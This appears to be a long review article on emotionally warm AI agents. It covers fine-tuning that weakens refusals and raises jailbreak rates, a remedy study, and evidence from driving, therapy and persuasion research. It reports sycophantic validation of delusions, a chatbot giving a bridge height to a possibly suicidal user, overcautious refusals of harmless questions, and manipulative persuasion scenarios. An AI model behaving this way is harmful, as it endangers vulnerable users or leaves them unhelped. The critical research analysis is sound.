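Cheung and Yang suspect that a model trained on ordinary supportive conversations learns to be kind and compliant together, because those conversations never require it to be kind while holding a limit. Their remedy is to train on examples in which a blunt, sceptical user gets a warm reply that calms the exchange without flattery. The woman with the loan application might write, "Skip the sympathy and tell me what goes in box four", and the model would answer in a friendly, steady tone. Like Shi and colleagues' adaptive tone, the remedy changes only the training examples.

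They chose disagreeable users after low agreeableness gave the best jailbreak result in a pilot study based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). For the pilot, they sorted PersonaFuse conversations into ten groups, one high and one low for each trait, and trained Llama on each group.

Two further experiments used GPT-4o to rewrite existing conversations. One used about 3,000 examples from ShareGPT, and the other 1,000 from MentalChat-16K, a collection of mental-health support conversations. The table again gives jailbreak success followed by harmful responses, both as percentages.

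| Source and version | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ShareGPT** | | | | |
| Before training | 40 / 78 | 61 / 78 | 38 / 67 | 96 / 88 |
| Warm replies | 49 / 32 | 36 / 78 | 52 / 77 | 56 / 82 |
| Disagreeable users, original replies | 36 / 31 | 32 / 77 | 18 / 64 | 22 / 71 |
| Disagreeable users, warm and calm replies | 41 / 38 | 27 / 72 | 42 / 62 | 28 / 72 |
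| **MentalChat-16K** | | | | |
| Before training | 51 / 78 | 59 / 78 | 39 / 67 | 95 / 88 |
| Warm replies | 74 / 86 | 61 / 87 | 25 / 62 | 61 / 83 |
| Disagreeable users, warm and calm replies | 66 / 65 | 53 / 78 | 8 / 32 | 34 / 76 |

Ordinary warmth training did not reliably weaken refusals here. Across the 16 comparisons with the untrained models, it raised the rate in seven, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in one. Without Llama, it raised the rate in seven of the remaining 12. The direction could also differ within the same model, as with SmolLM3, whose rate rose on one source and fell on the other.

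The remedy did better than ordinary warmth training in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was Qwen's harmful response rate on ShareGPT, although Cheung and Yang write that both measures improved on all four models. Eight of the 15 improvements were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The remedy did not always return a model's refusals to their original level. Even with the remedy, Qwen answered 66% of the harmful requests after training on the mental-health data, up from 51% before training.

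To find out what the rewritten replies contribute, an ablation kept the disagreeable users but used the original replies. This version had the lowest jailbreak rate on ShareGPT for every model except Mistral, but the models gained little or no warmth on the log-likelihood metric. Cheung and Yang conclude that disagreeable users protect refusals and the calm, rewritten replies restore warmth. SmolLM3 doesn't fit this account, since its warmth rose by 0.009 with or without the rewritten replies, and it refused far more often without them.

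The ablation also differs from ordinary warmth training in two ways, since it makes the users disagreeable and leaves the replies in their original tone. Its safety advantage could therefore come from the lack of warm replies. Only a comparison with a version that changes neither the users nor the replies would show whether the disagreeable users help.

The full remedy has a similar problem, because GPT-4o's instructions for writing the calm replies included refusing harmful requests when necessary and not agreeing with unsafe framing, while its instructions for the ordinary warm replies did not. Cheung and Yang correctly say that their method needs no safety labels, but some of its benefit may come from these explicit safety instructions.

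### Circularity and unstable scores

Cheung and Yang admit that their choice of trait was partly circular, because they selected low agreeableness using Llama and the 300-request test, then used both again in the main experiments. They argue that choosing one of ten groups leaves limited room for overfitting, and that the other three models are the main evidence that the method generalizes. In those models, the remedy beat ordinary warmth training in 11 of 12 comparisons, though only five of the differences were significant after correction. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for the very large reductions in Llama.

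The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to training. Before fine-tuning, Qwen had jailbreak rates of 40.0%, 40.3% and 51.0% in the three experiments, although Cheung and Yang used settings that should produce the same output each time. Fraser and colleagues also found surprising variation in safety results after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Differences of a few points, such as Qwen's 41% with the remedy and 40% before training, therefore mean little. The breakdown of Llama's results by type of harm also seems mislabelled, since its figures average to those of the first experiment instead of the second.

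### The angle between warmth and compliance

To explain their results, Cheung and Yang looked at the models' activations. They compared 100 exchanges in which a user wanted emotional support with 100 neutral ones, and 100 harmful requests that Llama had answered with 54 that it had refused. Each comparison gave a direction:

v = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

Here h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the average activations for the two sets, and dividing by the length of their difference gives every direction a length of 1. One comparison gives a "warmth" direction and the other a "compliance" direction.

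The cosine of the angle between the warmth and compliance directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose training moves a model's activations 10 units in the warmth direction. If the cosine is 0.85, this also moves them 8.5 units towards compliance, but if it is 0.03, only 0.3 units. Cheung and Yang propose that their remedy brings the two directions closer to a right angle, which lets a model become warmer without becoming more compliant. The table gives the cosine's average absolute value across the middle layers.

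| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.846 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Ordinary warmth training | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Remedy | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

They call this evidence "suggestive" because the remedy gave a lower cosine than ordinary warmth training in only three of the four models, and the cosine fell only modestly from its starting value except in Llama. They also warn that Llama's starting value may be high partly because compliance was defined using Llama's own behaviour.

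That label seems too favourable. Ordinary warmth training lowered the cosine in every model, including SmolLM3, whose refusals weakened after warm training on ShareGPT. The remedy lowered it further by at most 0.004. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations would have a cosine of about 0.01 on average, so there was hardly any alignment left to remove. In the other three models, the compliance direction still separates requests that Llama answered from those it refused, and these models may not answer and refuse the same requests.

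A stronger test would steer the models along each direction. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) did this for sycophancy, a related trait, and reports that steering a model away from it also made the model less warm, even after the researchers removed the overlap between the two directions. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), raising emotional arousal made models more likely to agree with users and to answer harmful requests, while changing how pleasant the emotion was had less consistent effects. If that holds for trained models, the calmness of the remedy's replies may matter more than their kindness.

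Refusal may also be too complex for one direction to represent. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that there are several refusal directions and that recognising harm is separate from refusing to help. A model trained for warmth could still recognise a dangerous request but be less likely to refuse it.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results probably differ in part because Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately kept refusals in their training data. They sampled equally from six types of conversation, one of which was refusals, so their models were still trained on examples of declining a request warmly. They found these examples by searching for phrases such as "Unfortunately", so some may not have involved harmful requests. A collection of emotional conversations such as EmpatheticDialogues provides little training in refusing.

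Cheung and Yang also trained more aggressively. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, was 20 times the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. They trained for five passes through the data, while Ibrahim and colleagues tested their models after two.

The choice of test can also change the result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a version of Llama-8B fine-tuned on mathematics problems looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

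The two studies also scored refusals differently. Ibrahim and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response began to answer the request or showed willingness to. Its judgements matched each human rater's about 92% of the time, with two raters in total. On the 300-request test, Cheung and Yang searched for about 30 phrases such as "I cannot" and counted a response as harmful if it contained none of them. This method could count a gentle refusal in unusual words as harmful. It could also count a harmful answer as a refusal if the model opened with "I'm sorry you're going through this", which is a particular risk with warm models.

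Warmth training can change how often a model uses refusal phrases even when requests are harmless. On ordinary medical questions, Ibrahim and colleagues found refusal phrases in 708 responses from the original Llama-8B but only 56 from the warm version. Phrase counts may therefore reflect a change in style as well as in willingness to help.

A response can avoid harmful content and still be a poor refusal. In one example that Cheung and Yang present as a warm refusal, the model claimed not to understand a violent request and offered to help if the user explained further. In another example, a five-turn conversation about computer security, the model opened every reply with the same general description, even when the question was harmless. The models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell slightly, by 1.5 to 3.9 points, but Cheung and Yang did not measure how often the models refused harmless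 requests. A model that avoids many questions could therefore appear safe on their tests without being very useful.

Cheung and Yang tested only small models, so their results may not apply to large commercial chatbots. But developers building companion apps can use small open models, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect many such developers to use simple fine-tuning. The most useful next experiment for these developers would be to train the same model on warm conversations with and without refusals, at both learning rates, and have people check a sample of the answers.

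## Do emotionally responsive agents keep people safer?

Refusal tests check what an agent writes, not whether anyone crashed a car, recovered from depression or survived a crisis. Far fewer studies measure those outcomes than measure how caring an agent sounds.

### Sounding caring

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), a review in the British Medical Bulletin, found that chatbots scored higher for empathy than healthcare professionals in 13 of 15 studies. The studies relied mainly on written replies, and the raters were often people other than the patients. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pooled four studies and found that replies written with AI involvement scored 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy than replies from physicians alone, though this estimate is rough (95%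 confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means the average reply with AI involvement would score higher than about 85% of the replies from physicians alone.

This large difference in perception may matter a good deal to patients who feel rushed by their doctor. But a reply could soothe a man with chest pain and score highly for empathy without telling him to go to hospital. Since training for warmth can make a model less accurate, a high empathy score is poor evidence that a patient is safer.

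### Matching a car's voice to the driver's mood

Driving gives researchers outcomes they can count. *Improving automotive safety by pairing driver emotion and car voice emotion* (Nass, Jonsson and colleagues, 2005) tested whether a car's voice should match the driver's mood. *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State* (Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

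The researchers showed 40 adults short film clips, which were happy for half of them and sad or disturbing for the rest. Each person then drove for about 15 minutes in a PlayStation 2 driving game with a steering wheel and pedals. During the drive, a recorded female voice made 36 remarks, including questions about how the car was performing. Half of each group heard an energetic, happy voice and half heard a subdued, sad one. The words were the same for everyone, and drivers could answer as much or as little as they liked.

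Drivers who heard a voice that matched their mood had, on average, less than half as many accidents as those who heard a mismatched one. Upset drivers, for example, did better with a subdued voice than with a cheerful one. Drivers also talked more to a matching voice, but there was no sign that this made them crash more.

The effect is striking, but the evidence for it is thin. Jonsson and colleagues give the accident counts only in a chart, on a scale that runs to 12. That is a lot of accidents for one short drive, which suggests that the game did not simulate real driving well. With only 40 people spread over four conditions, a few clumsy players could change the result. They report the effect as significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic, F(1,36) = 4.10, is just below the required 4.11. Matched drivers also tended to react faster to a horn, but that difference was not significant.

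The experiment isolates tone of voice, which most later studies do not. But it didn't test an agent that responds to emotion, because the researchers induced the moods and assigned the voices themselves. A real system would have to detect the driver's mood and adjust its voice to match at a suitable speed. Jonsson and colleagues warn that a voice that changed too fast would tire drivers and seem disturbed instead of empathetic. They suggest that matching helps because people find it easier to attend to a voice that matches their emotion. If so, the voice might help even drivers who don't think it cares about them.

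### Adding empathy to a voice assistant

Braun, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies*, came closer to varying only empathy. They asked 60 BMW employees to recall an event that had made them angry or sad and retell it aloud while following another car in a high-quality simulator. Each person then tried several systems, including two voice assistants. The plain assistant said it had detected distraction and offered the radio. The empathic one asked whether the driver was all right, said it sometimes felt the same way, and offered music. Both then played a neutral radio clip.

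Drivers found the empathic assistant more pleasant than having no assistant, and their anger and sadness fell most after using it, though not significantly more than with the other systems. Their driving didn't improve. Neither assistant significantly changed how steadily they kept to their lane, and nobody in any condition had an accident. The empathic assistant also put a higher load on their hearing than silence did, and Braun and colleagues suggest that this may have cancelled out the benefit of a better mood. In their abstract, they still recommend such assistants as a way to enable safer driving, but their measurements don't show that driving became safer. Seventeen of the 60 drivers noticed no difference between the two assistants, so the empathic one may have shown too little empathy to have an effect.

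A smaller experiment had a more favourable result. In *I See You*, Choe and Jeon (2023) divided 30 drivers among three agents that reacted to frustrating events on the road, one with affective empathy, one with cognitive empathy and one with none. They report that drivers with the affective agent drove more safely and had fewer negative feelings. However, their abstract gives no effect sizes, and it describes the third condition both as a non-empathic agent and as no agent. If the third group had no agent, comparing it with the others cannot separate the effect of empathy from the effect of being spoken to.

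### A language model in the passenger seat

Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT on the Road*, put GPT-4 into a moving simulator as an agent named CARA. Forty drivers, with an average age of 24, each completed three drives of about 15 minutes with hazards such as a child stepping into the road or a car cutting in. One drive had no agent. In another, a voice spoke a scripted sentence of sympathy after each hazard. In the third, drivers heard the same sentences and could also talk to CARA whenever they wished.

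A human operator triggered the sympathetic sentences in both conditions so that every driver would hear the same wording. The study therefore compares an empathic agent that can hold a conversation with one that can't. The table shows the standard deviations of three aspects of driving, where lower numbers mean steadier driving.

| Aspect of driving | No agent | Scripted sympathy | Scripted sympathy and conversation |
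|---|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration and braking | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Position in the lane | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Conversation made driving significantly steadier on all three measures. The scripted sympathy did little for forward acceleration and nothing for lane position. For sideways acceleration, it might account for up to half of the total improvement, but that share could instead come from the agent's mere presence.

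Steady driving is also only an indirect measure of safety, because Bond and colleagues did not report crashes. A driver might hold a steady speed because he is alert, or because he is so absorbed in a trivia game with CARA that he changes speed less often than he should. None of the drivers had used ChatGPT's voice feature while driving before, so novelty may also have kept them alert.

ETSC's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from the UK and China compared five conditions in simulated late-night drives: silence, passive listening, attentive listening, repeating phrases, and answering questions. Repeating and answering worked best, leaving drivers less sleepy and steadier in their lane. Because repeating a phrase involves no empathy, these results and those for CARA suggest that an agent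 helps drivers mostly by keeping them talking.

Drivers also reported more emotional trust in CARA than in the scripted agent (3.77 against 2.63), but not significantly more trust in its competence. CARA failed to handle about 35% of their requests adequately, partly because of connection and speech-recognition problems. Drivers can evidently feel emotional trust in an agent that often fails to handle their requests. On a real road, that could be dangerous if the agent invented a speed limit or wrongly said a lane was clear.

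### The Therabot trial

Unlike driving, mental health has a randomised trial with patients. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) tested Therabot, a text chatbot from Dartmouth College. The researchers recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), 106 of them had unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks. The other 104 were put on a waiting list without access.

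All three groups of patients improved more with Therabot than without it. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, Therabot users' scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in four weeks, compared with 2.6 points for people on the waiting list. More than two-fifths of the improvement might therefore have happened without Therabot. People at risk of an eating disorder reported 19% less concern about their weight and body image on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

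Staff reviewed the chatbot's messages to patients after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore supports a chatbot supervised by trained people, and the researchers conclude that AI therapy still critically needs oversight from clinicians. Without the staff, the same chatbot might have produced similar average scores but also a few terrible outcomes, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

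A waiting list is also a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting nothing yet, and some may put off looking for other help. Therabot's users received attention, a daily prompt and a reason to expect to get better, any of which can improve questionnaire scores. Dartmouth describes the gains as comparable to those reported for outpatient therapy, but those figures come from other studies of different patients.

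### Empathy or therapy?

Even if Therabot caused the whole difference, its empathy may not be the reason. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues on the promise of agents that combine evidence-based techniques, such as learning to question a catastrophic thought, with "nonspecific factors". Most kinds of therapy share these factors, which include warmth, attention and a good relationship with the therapist. Therabot's developers deliberately included both the techniques and the nonspecific factors, and everyone in the treatment group received both.

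According to The Mental Elf, a site that appraises mental health research, the researchers attribute Therabot's success to its basis in established therapies, its availability at any hour, and its open-ended, personalised conversation. Empathy could be part of the last factor, but we can't tell from the trial how much any of them contributed.

Other experiments have varied empathy more directly. In *Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion on Mood*, De Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas (2020) made people feel left out on a simulated social network, then had them talk to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot replied with empathy were in a better mood afterwards than those whose chatbot merely acknowledged their answers. This is good evidence that empathy can comfort someone for a few minutes. Empathy may do less for lasting habits, since relationship-building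 did not significantly increase exercise in Bickmore and Picard's month-long experiment.

Warmth could still matter by keeping people in treatment. Someone who likes a chatbot may come back for a twentieth session and complete exercises she would have abandoned with a colder one. Her recovery would then depend on both the warmth and the exercises. Comparing only patients with equal hours of use would hide this benefit, because it comes from the extra hours.

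### Signs of a crisis

A crisis leaves less room for mistakes than an ordinary therapy session. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote messages that showed signs of suicidal thinking, delusion, hallucination, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and sent them to general models, including GPT-4o, and to commercial therapy chatbots. Licensed therapists responded appropriately to these messages 93% of the time, while the therapy chatbots did so less than 60% of the time.

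In one test, the user mentions having just lost a job and then asks about tall bridges nearby. One therapy chatbot said it was sorry about the job and then gave the height of a bridge. It failed to recognize that the user might be considering suicide, but a rater who scored only sympathy might have found the reply acceptable. The reply resembles the warm one given to the woman with the loan application, except that here the consequences could be fatal.

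When a user claimed to be dead and wondered why everyone was acting normally, models often failed to question the delusion. Moore and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is the cause. A good clinician can take the person's fear seriously without accepting the belief behind it, but a model that has learned to validate feelings may validate the belief too. Mania is harder still for a system that aims to improve mood, because a manic person may already feel wonderful. If a user wants to spend her savings on a plan that came to her after three nights without sleep, enthusiasm will please her more than caution.

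In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) examined how chatbots respond to questions about suicide at different levels of risk. Clinicians sorted 30 questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions and never directly answered the very high-risk ones. Between these extremes, their responses did not follow the clinicians' judgement. Gemini often declined even harmless questions, such as requests for basic statistics, which could leave a worried parent or a student without help.

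Developers can improve these scores. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes changes made to GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. The share of replies that met OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91% on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% on conversations about psychosis and mania. OpenAI chose the conversations, wrote the standard and scored the replies automatically, so outside tests would be more convincing. Still, gains this large make it risky to judge current models by results for GPT-4o.

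All of these tests score the text of the agent's replies, so they measure only how safely the agent itself behaves. A reply that meets every clinical standard may give the number of a crisis line that the user never calls. To learn whether the replies keep people safer, researchers would have to track what users do afterward.

### Replika users who say it stopped them

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika, a companion app, for at least a month. Most were lonely by a standard measure. Thirty of them, or 3%, said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

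Some of the students may be alive because a chatbot answered in the middle of the night, when nobody else would have. But the survey can't show that Replika was the cause. Suicidal thoughts often rise and fall over hours or days, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many of the students would have felt better soon afterwards whatever they did. A student who talked to Replika that night will naturally credit it, just as she might have credited a phone call to a friend or a night's sleep.

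The survey also leaves out the people who could report the opposite. Students whom Replika made feel worse may have deleted it within the month, and anyone who died could not take part. If the app helped 30 students through a crisis and deepened the despair of 30 others, most of whom stopped using it, the survey would record nearly all the successes and few of the failures. To estimate the app's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar lonely students who didn't have it, and follow everyone in both groups, including those who stopped using it.

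### A trial that could settle the matter

A decisive mental health trial would compare four versions of one language model. Two would teach the same recognised set of therapeutic exercises, and two would offer only ordinary conversation. Within each pair, one version would be warm and the other neutral but polite. The researchers would hold everything else constant, including the facts given, the length of the replies, the hours of access, the reminders and the rules for handling a crisis. The trial would show the separate effects of warmth and the exercises, and whether the exercises work better when a warm agent teaches them.

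This would still not show whether an agent needs to respond to each person's feelings, since being kind to everyone in the same way might work just as well. Researchers could test this with two groups of drivers. One group would hear a voice whose tone followed their own mood, while each driver in the other group would hear the sequence of tones produced for somebody else. Both groups would hear the same words and the same mix of cheerful and subdued speech, so only the match with the driver's mood would differ. The researchers would then count crashes, near misses and emergency braking over months of driving, and treat ratings of the voice as secondary.

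Detecting a change in the rate of rare events takes far more people than any of these experiments had. Suppose that 1% of participants in a mental health trial would attempt suicide during follow-up, and that a better agent would halve that rate (both figures are invented). Researchers would need about 4,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Therabot's treatment group had 106. A smaller trial could measure depression well enough, but it would provide little evidence about whether the agent saves lives.

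A trial would need human supervision, because no ethics committee should allow suicidal people to be left alone with an untested chatbot. But when staff step in to protect people, it becomes harder to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving every group the same supervision and counting each intervention as an outcome. They could also avoid telling supervisors which version they are reading, although the style of the messages might reveal it. Clinicians who did not know which version a patient had used would assess the patient's symptoms. They would repeat the assessment months after access ended, because an agent that people come to depend on could look best while they still have it.

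## Does emotional responsiveness make an agent more persuasive?

Large experiments show that chatbots can change people's political opinions, weaken their belief in conspiracy theories and raise money for charity, but few of these experiments test whether warmth or empathy makes chatbots more persuasive. In the experiment that comes closest to isolating warmth, a friendlier tone on its own made a chatbot less persuasive.

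### Four routes from emotion to influence

Suppose the woman with the loan application is writing to a chatbot run by a lender that wants her to sign. The chatbot's warm manner might lead her to like and trust it, and to believe what it tells her about the interest. If it describes her panic accurately, she might feel understood and assume that its advice fits her situation. It could make an emotional appeal, dwelling on eviction until she signs out of fear. It could also hold back the offer until her messages sound most desperate.

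These routes can operate together, but each needs its own test.

| Route | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Liking and trust | The same arguments change more minds when a warm agent makes them, and a rise in liking or trust accounts for the difference |
| Feeling understood | An agent that responds to this person's feelings changes more minds than an equally kind one that does not, using the same arguments |
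| Emotional appeal | The same facts have more effect when the message also arouses an emotion such as fear or pity |
| Timing | The same request succeeds more often when the agent chooses the moment by the person's mood than when it chooses at random |

Ratings of an agent's warmth that people give after a conversation are weak evidence that warmth made it more persuasive. People who have just changed their minds may rate the agent as warm and perceptive because it convinced them, so perceived warmth could correlate with persuasion even if warmth had no effect.

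### The same arguments in a warmer tone

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied an AI assistant's warmth but kept its arguments fixed. The study's 407 UK participants read about Harborview, an invented city that was planning flood barriers. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended a budget that set money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned the assistant, which was built on GPT-5.4 and drew on the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone. Afterwards, they made the decision and rated their confidence again.

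The warm assistant praised people's questions and added emojis, while the neutral one did neither. Half the participants in each group also got explanations framed around their own work, studies or hobbies. The researchers call this contextualization.

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding warmth alone made the drop in confidence in the experts 7.2 points smaller, and adding contextualization alone made it 7.1 points smaller. Adding both made it 3.6 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the contextualized assistants, the warm one was slightly more persuasive than the neutral one. Averaged across plain and contextualized explanations, warmth made the drop less than 2 points smaller.

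The estimated 7.2-point loss is also imprecise. Given its standard error, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points, and the sample was large enough to reliably detect only effects of at least 9 or 10 points. Studies of this size that find a smaller effect often overestimate it. The loss was no longer significant once Yazan and colleagues adjusted for the length and readability of the answers, though warmth itself changed both. The experiment is therefore better evidence that warmth gives no large advantage than that it does harm.

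The study also found no evidence that warmth persuades by building trust. Participants did not trust the warm assistant significantly more, and the estimated effect of warmth through trust was close to zero. People who had more trust in the assistant's competence moved further from the experts, but those who felt more emotional trust moved less. Participants rated their trust only after deciding, so these associations don't show what caused what.

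Tone made no detectable difference to people's decisions. With each version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. Every group talked to an assistant, so some people may have switched only because the researchers asked them twice. But the difference between the two rates suggests that the assistant had considerable influence even without a warm tone.

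However, praise and emojis are a shallow kind of warmth. Participants rated even the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the study compared a fairly friendly agent with a friendlier one. Participants also weren't upset about Harborview, so they gave the assistant no feelings to respond to. An agent that recognised real distress might have a different effect.

Other studies also suggest that how much people like an agent does not always match how much it influences them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements, although the 53 participants who rated it found it no more likeable or convincing than a control chatbot. By contrast, users in Bickmore and Picard's earlier study liked and trusted the exercise adviser Laura more but did not follow its advice more.

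Some evidence suggests that rapport can make agents more persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025), each participant talked with two AI agents, one trying to persuade and the other apparently open to persuasion. Participants changed their attitudes most when the second agent gave in and the conversation had included an icebreaker. The icebreaker may have made participants like the agents more. It may also have made the second agent seem more like a fellow participant whose example was worth following, which has little to do with empathy.

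### Facts, rapport and conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered each of them evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. This contrasts with an influential view that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs, which would explain why facts so often fail to change them. That view makes empathy seem likely to matter when trying to change these beliefs.

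The chatbot was also polite and patient, so people may have changed their minds because they finally felt listened to. The researchers tested this by instructing the chatbot to stop building rapport and just present the facts. Rand told Nieman Lab that it "still works just as well". *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, in which the effect persisted despite most of the changes.

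A special trust in machines doesn't seem to explain the effect either. According to *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations work even when people think the AI is human. Rand reported a smaller effect among people who trusted AI less, but the conversations still worked on those who strongly distrusted it, so trust may help without being necessary.

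Removing rapport directly tests whether it matters, and the result makes it unlikely that kindness explained most of the chatbot's persuasive effect. But a chatbot debunking a conspiracy theory usually has plenty of good evidence to present. Rapport might matter much more for a chatbot selling a bad loan, which lacks such evidence.

### Listening or informing

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared several strategies, including one that resembles empathy. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked about a political issue with one of 19 language models. Each model received one of eight prompts at random. A basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could, another told it to supply facts and evidence, and a third was based on deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners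 listen without judgement and exchange personal stories.

The basic prompt shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the prompt that asked for facts shifted them by 10.6. Deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. So did moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values. Every method tested for tailoring messages to the individual added less than 1 point.

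These comparisons do not hold the arguments constant, because a model that uses its turns to listen has less room for evidence. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when prompted to use facts, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Deep canvassing may have been less persuasive because it left less room for information. A model that listened and still made 25 checkable claims might have been as persuasive as the one prompted to use facts, or more so.

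Tone could explain more of the effect in another part of the study. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of those points. Better-chosen arguments could explain the rest, but so could warmth or a more sympathetic style, which a count of claims would not measure.

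### Beating champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive newer models and people were on ten UK policy questions. The AI shifted opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly chosen members of the public, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

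Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over it, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. To find out why the AI won, the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. Its checkable claims then fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters whom the researchers had coached on its methods. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

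Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed, they rated the strength of its arguments and how much they learned about 12 points lower out of 100 each, and felt 6.8 points less understood. They also rated the AI 7.5 points more human, but this evidently did not make up for its having less to say.

Feeling understood might still have contributed to persuasion, since the two fell together. A longer reply can answer more of what a person has said, which may make them feel heard as well as better informed. The slowed AI differed from the normal one in length, speed and number of claims, so the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

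In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or attentive questions rather than facts. Those conversations changed opinions no more than the fact-led ones. The comparison is weakened because persuaders chose their own approach. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a recent experiment in which high-quality, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. That experiment is the most direct evidence here about the effect of feeling understood, though the listeners were people rather than AI agents.

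These findings show that AI can persuade people, probably mainly by supplying more information. They don't show what empathy contributes, because every model in the debates was prompted to provide information and none was prompted to be warm. One concern is that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

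### Appeals for money

Facts may matter less when the aim is to get someone to act. One part of the 2026 study compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for Save the Children. After a conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p.

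Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers and better at arousing emotion. These ratings don't establish that empathy led people to donate. The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation achieves, and participants rated it higher on all 14 questions about its methods, which Hackenburg and colleagues think may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". About four and a half months later, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

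Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, varied the emotional appeal itself. They had 360 people chat for three minutes with a GPT-4o agent raising money for an invented wildlife charity, then split a virtual €10 between that charity and one they already favoured. The agent was emotional or rational, optimistic or pessimistic, and authoritative or submissive, which made eight versions. Emotional agents told personal stories full of grief or joy, and rational ones cited statistics.

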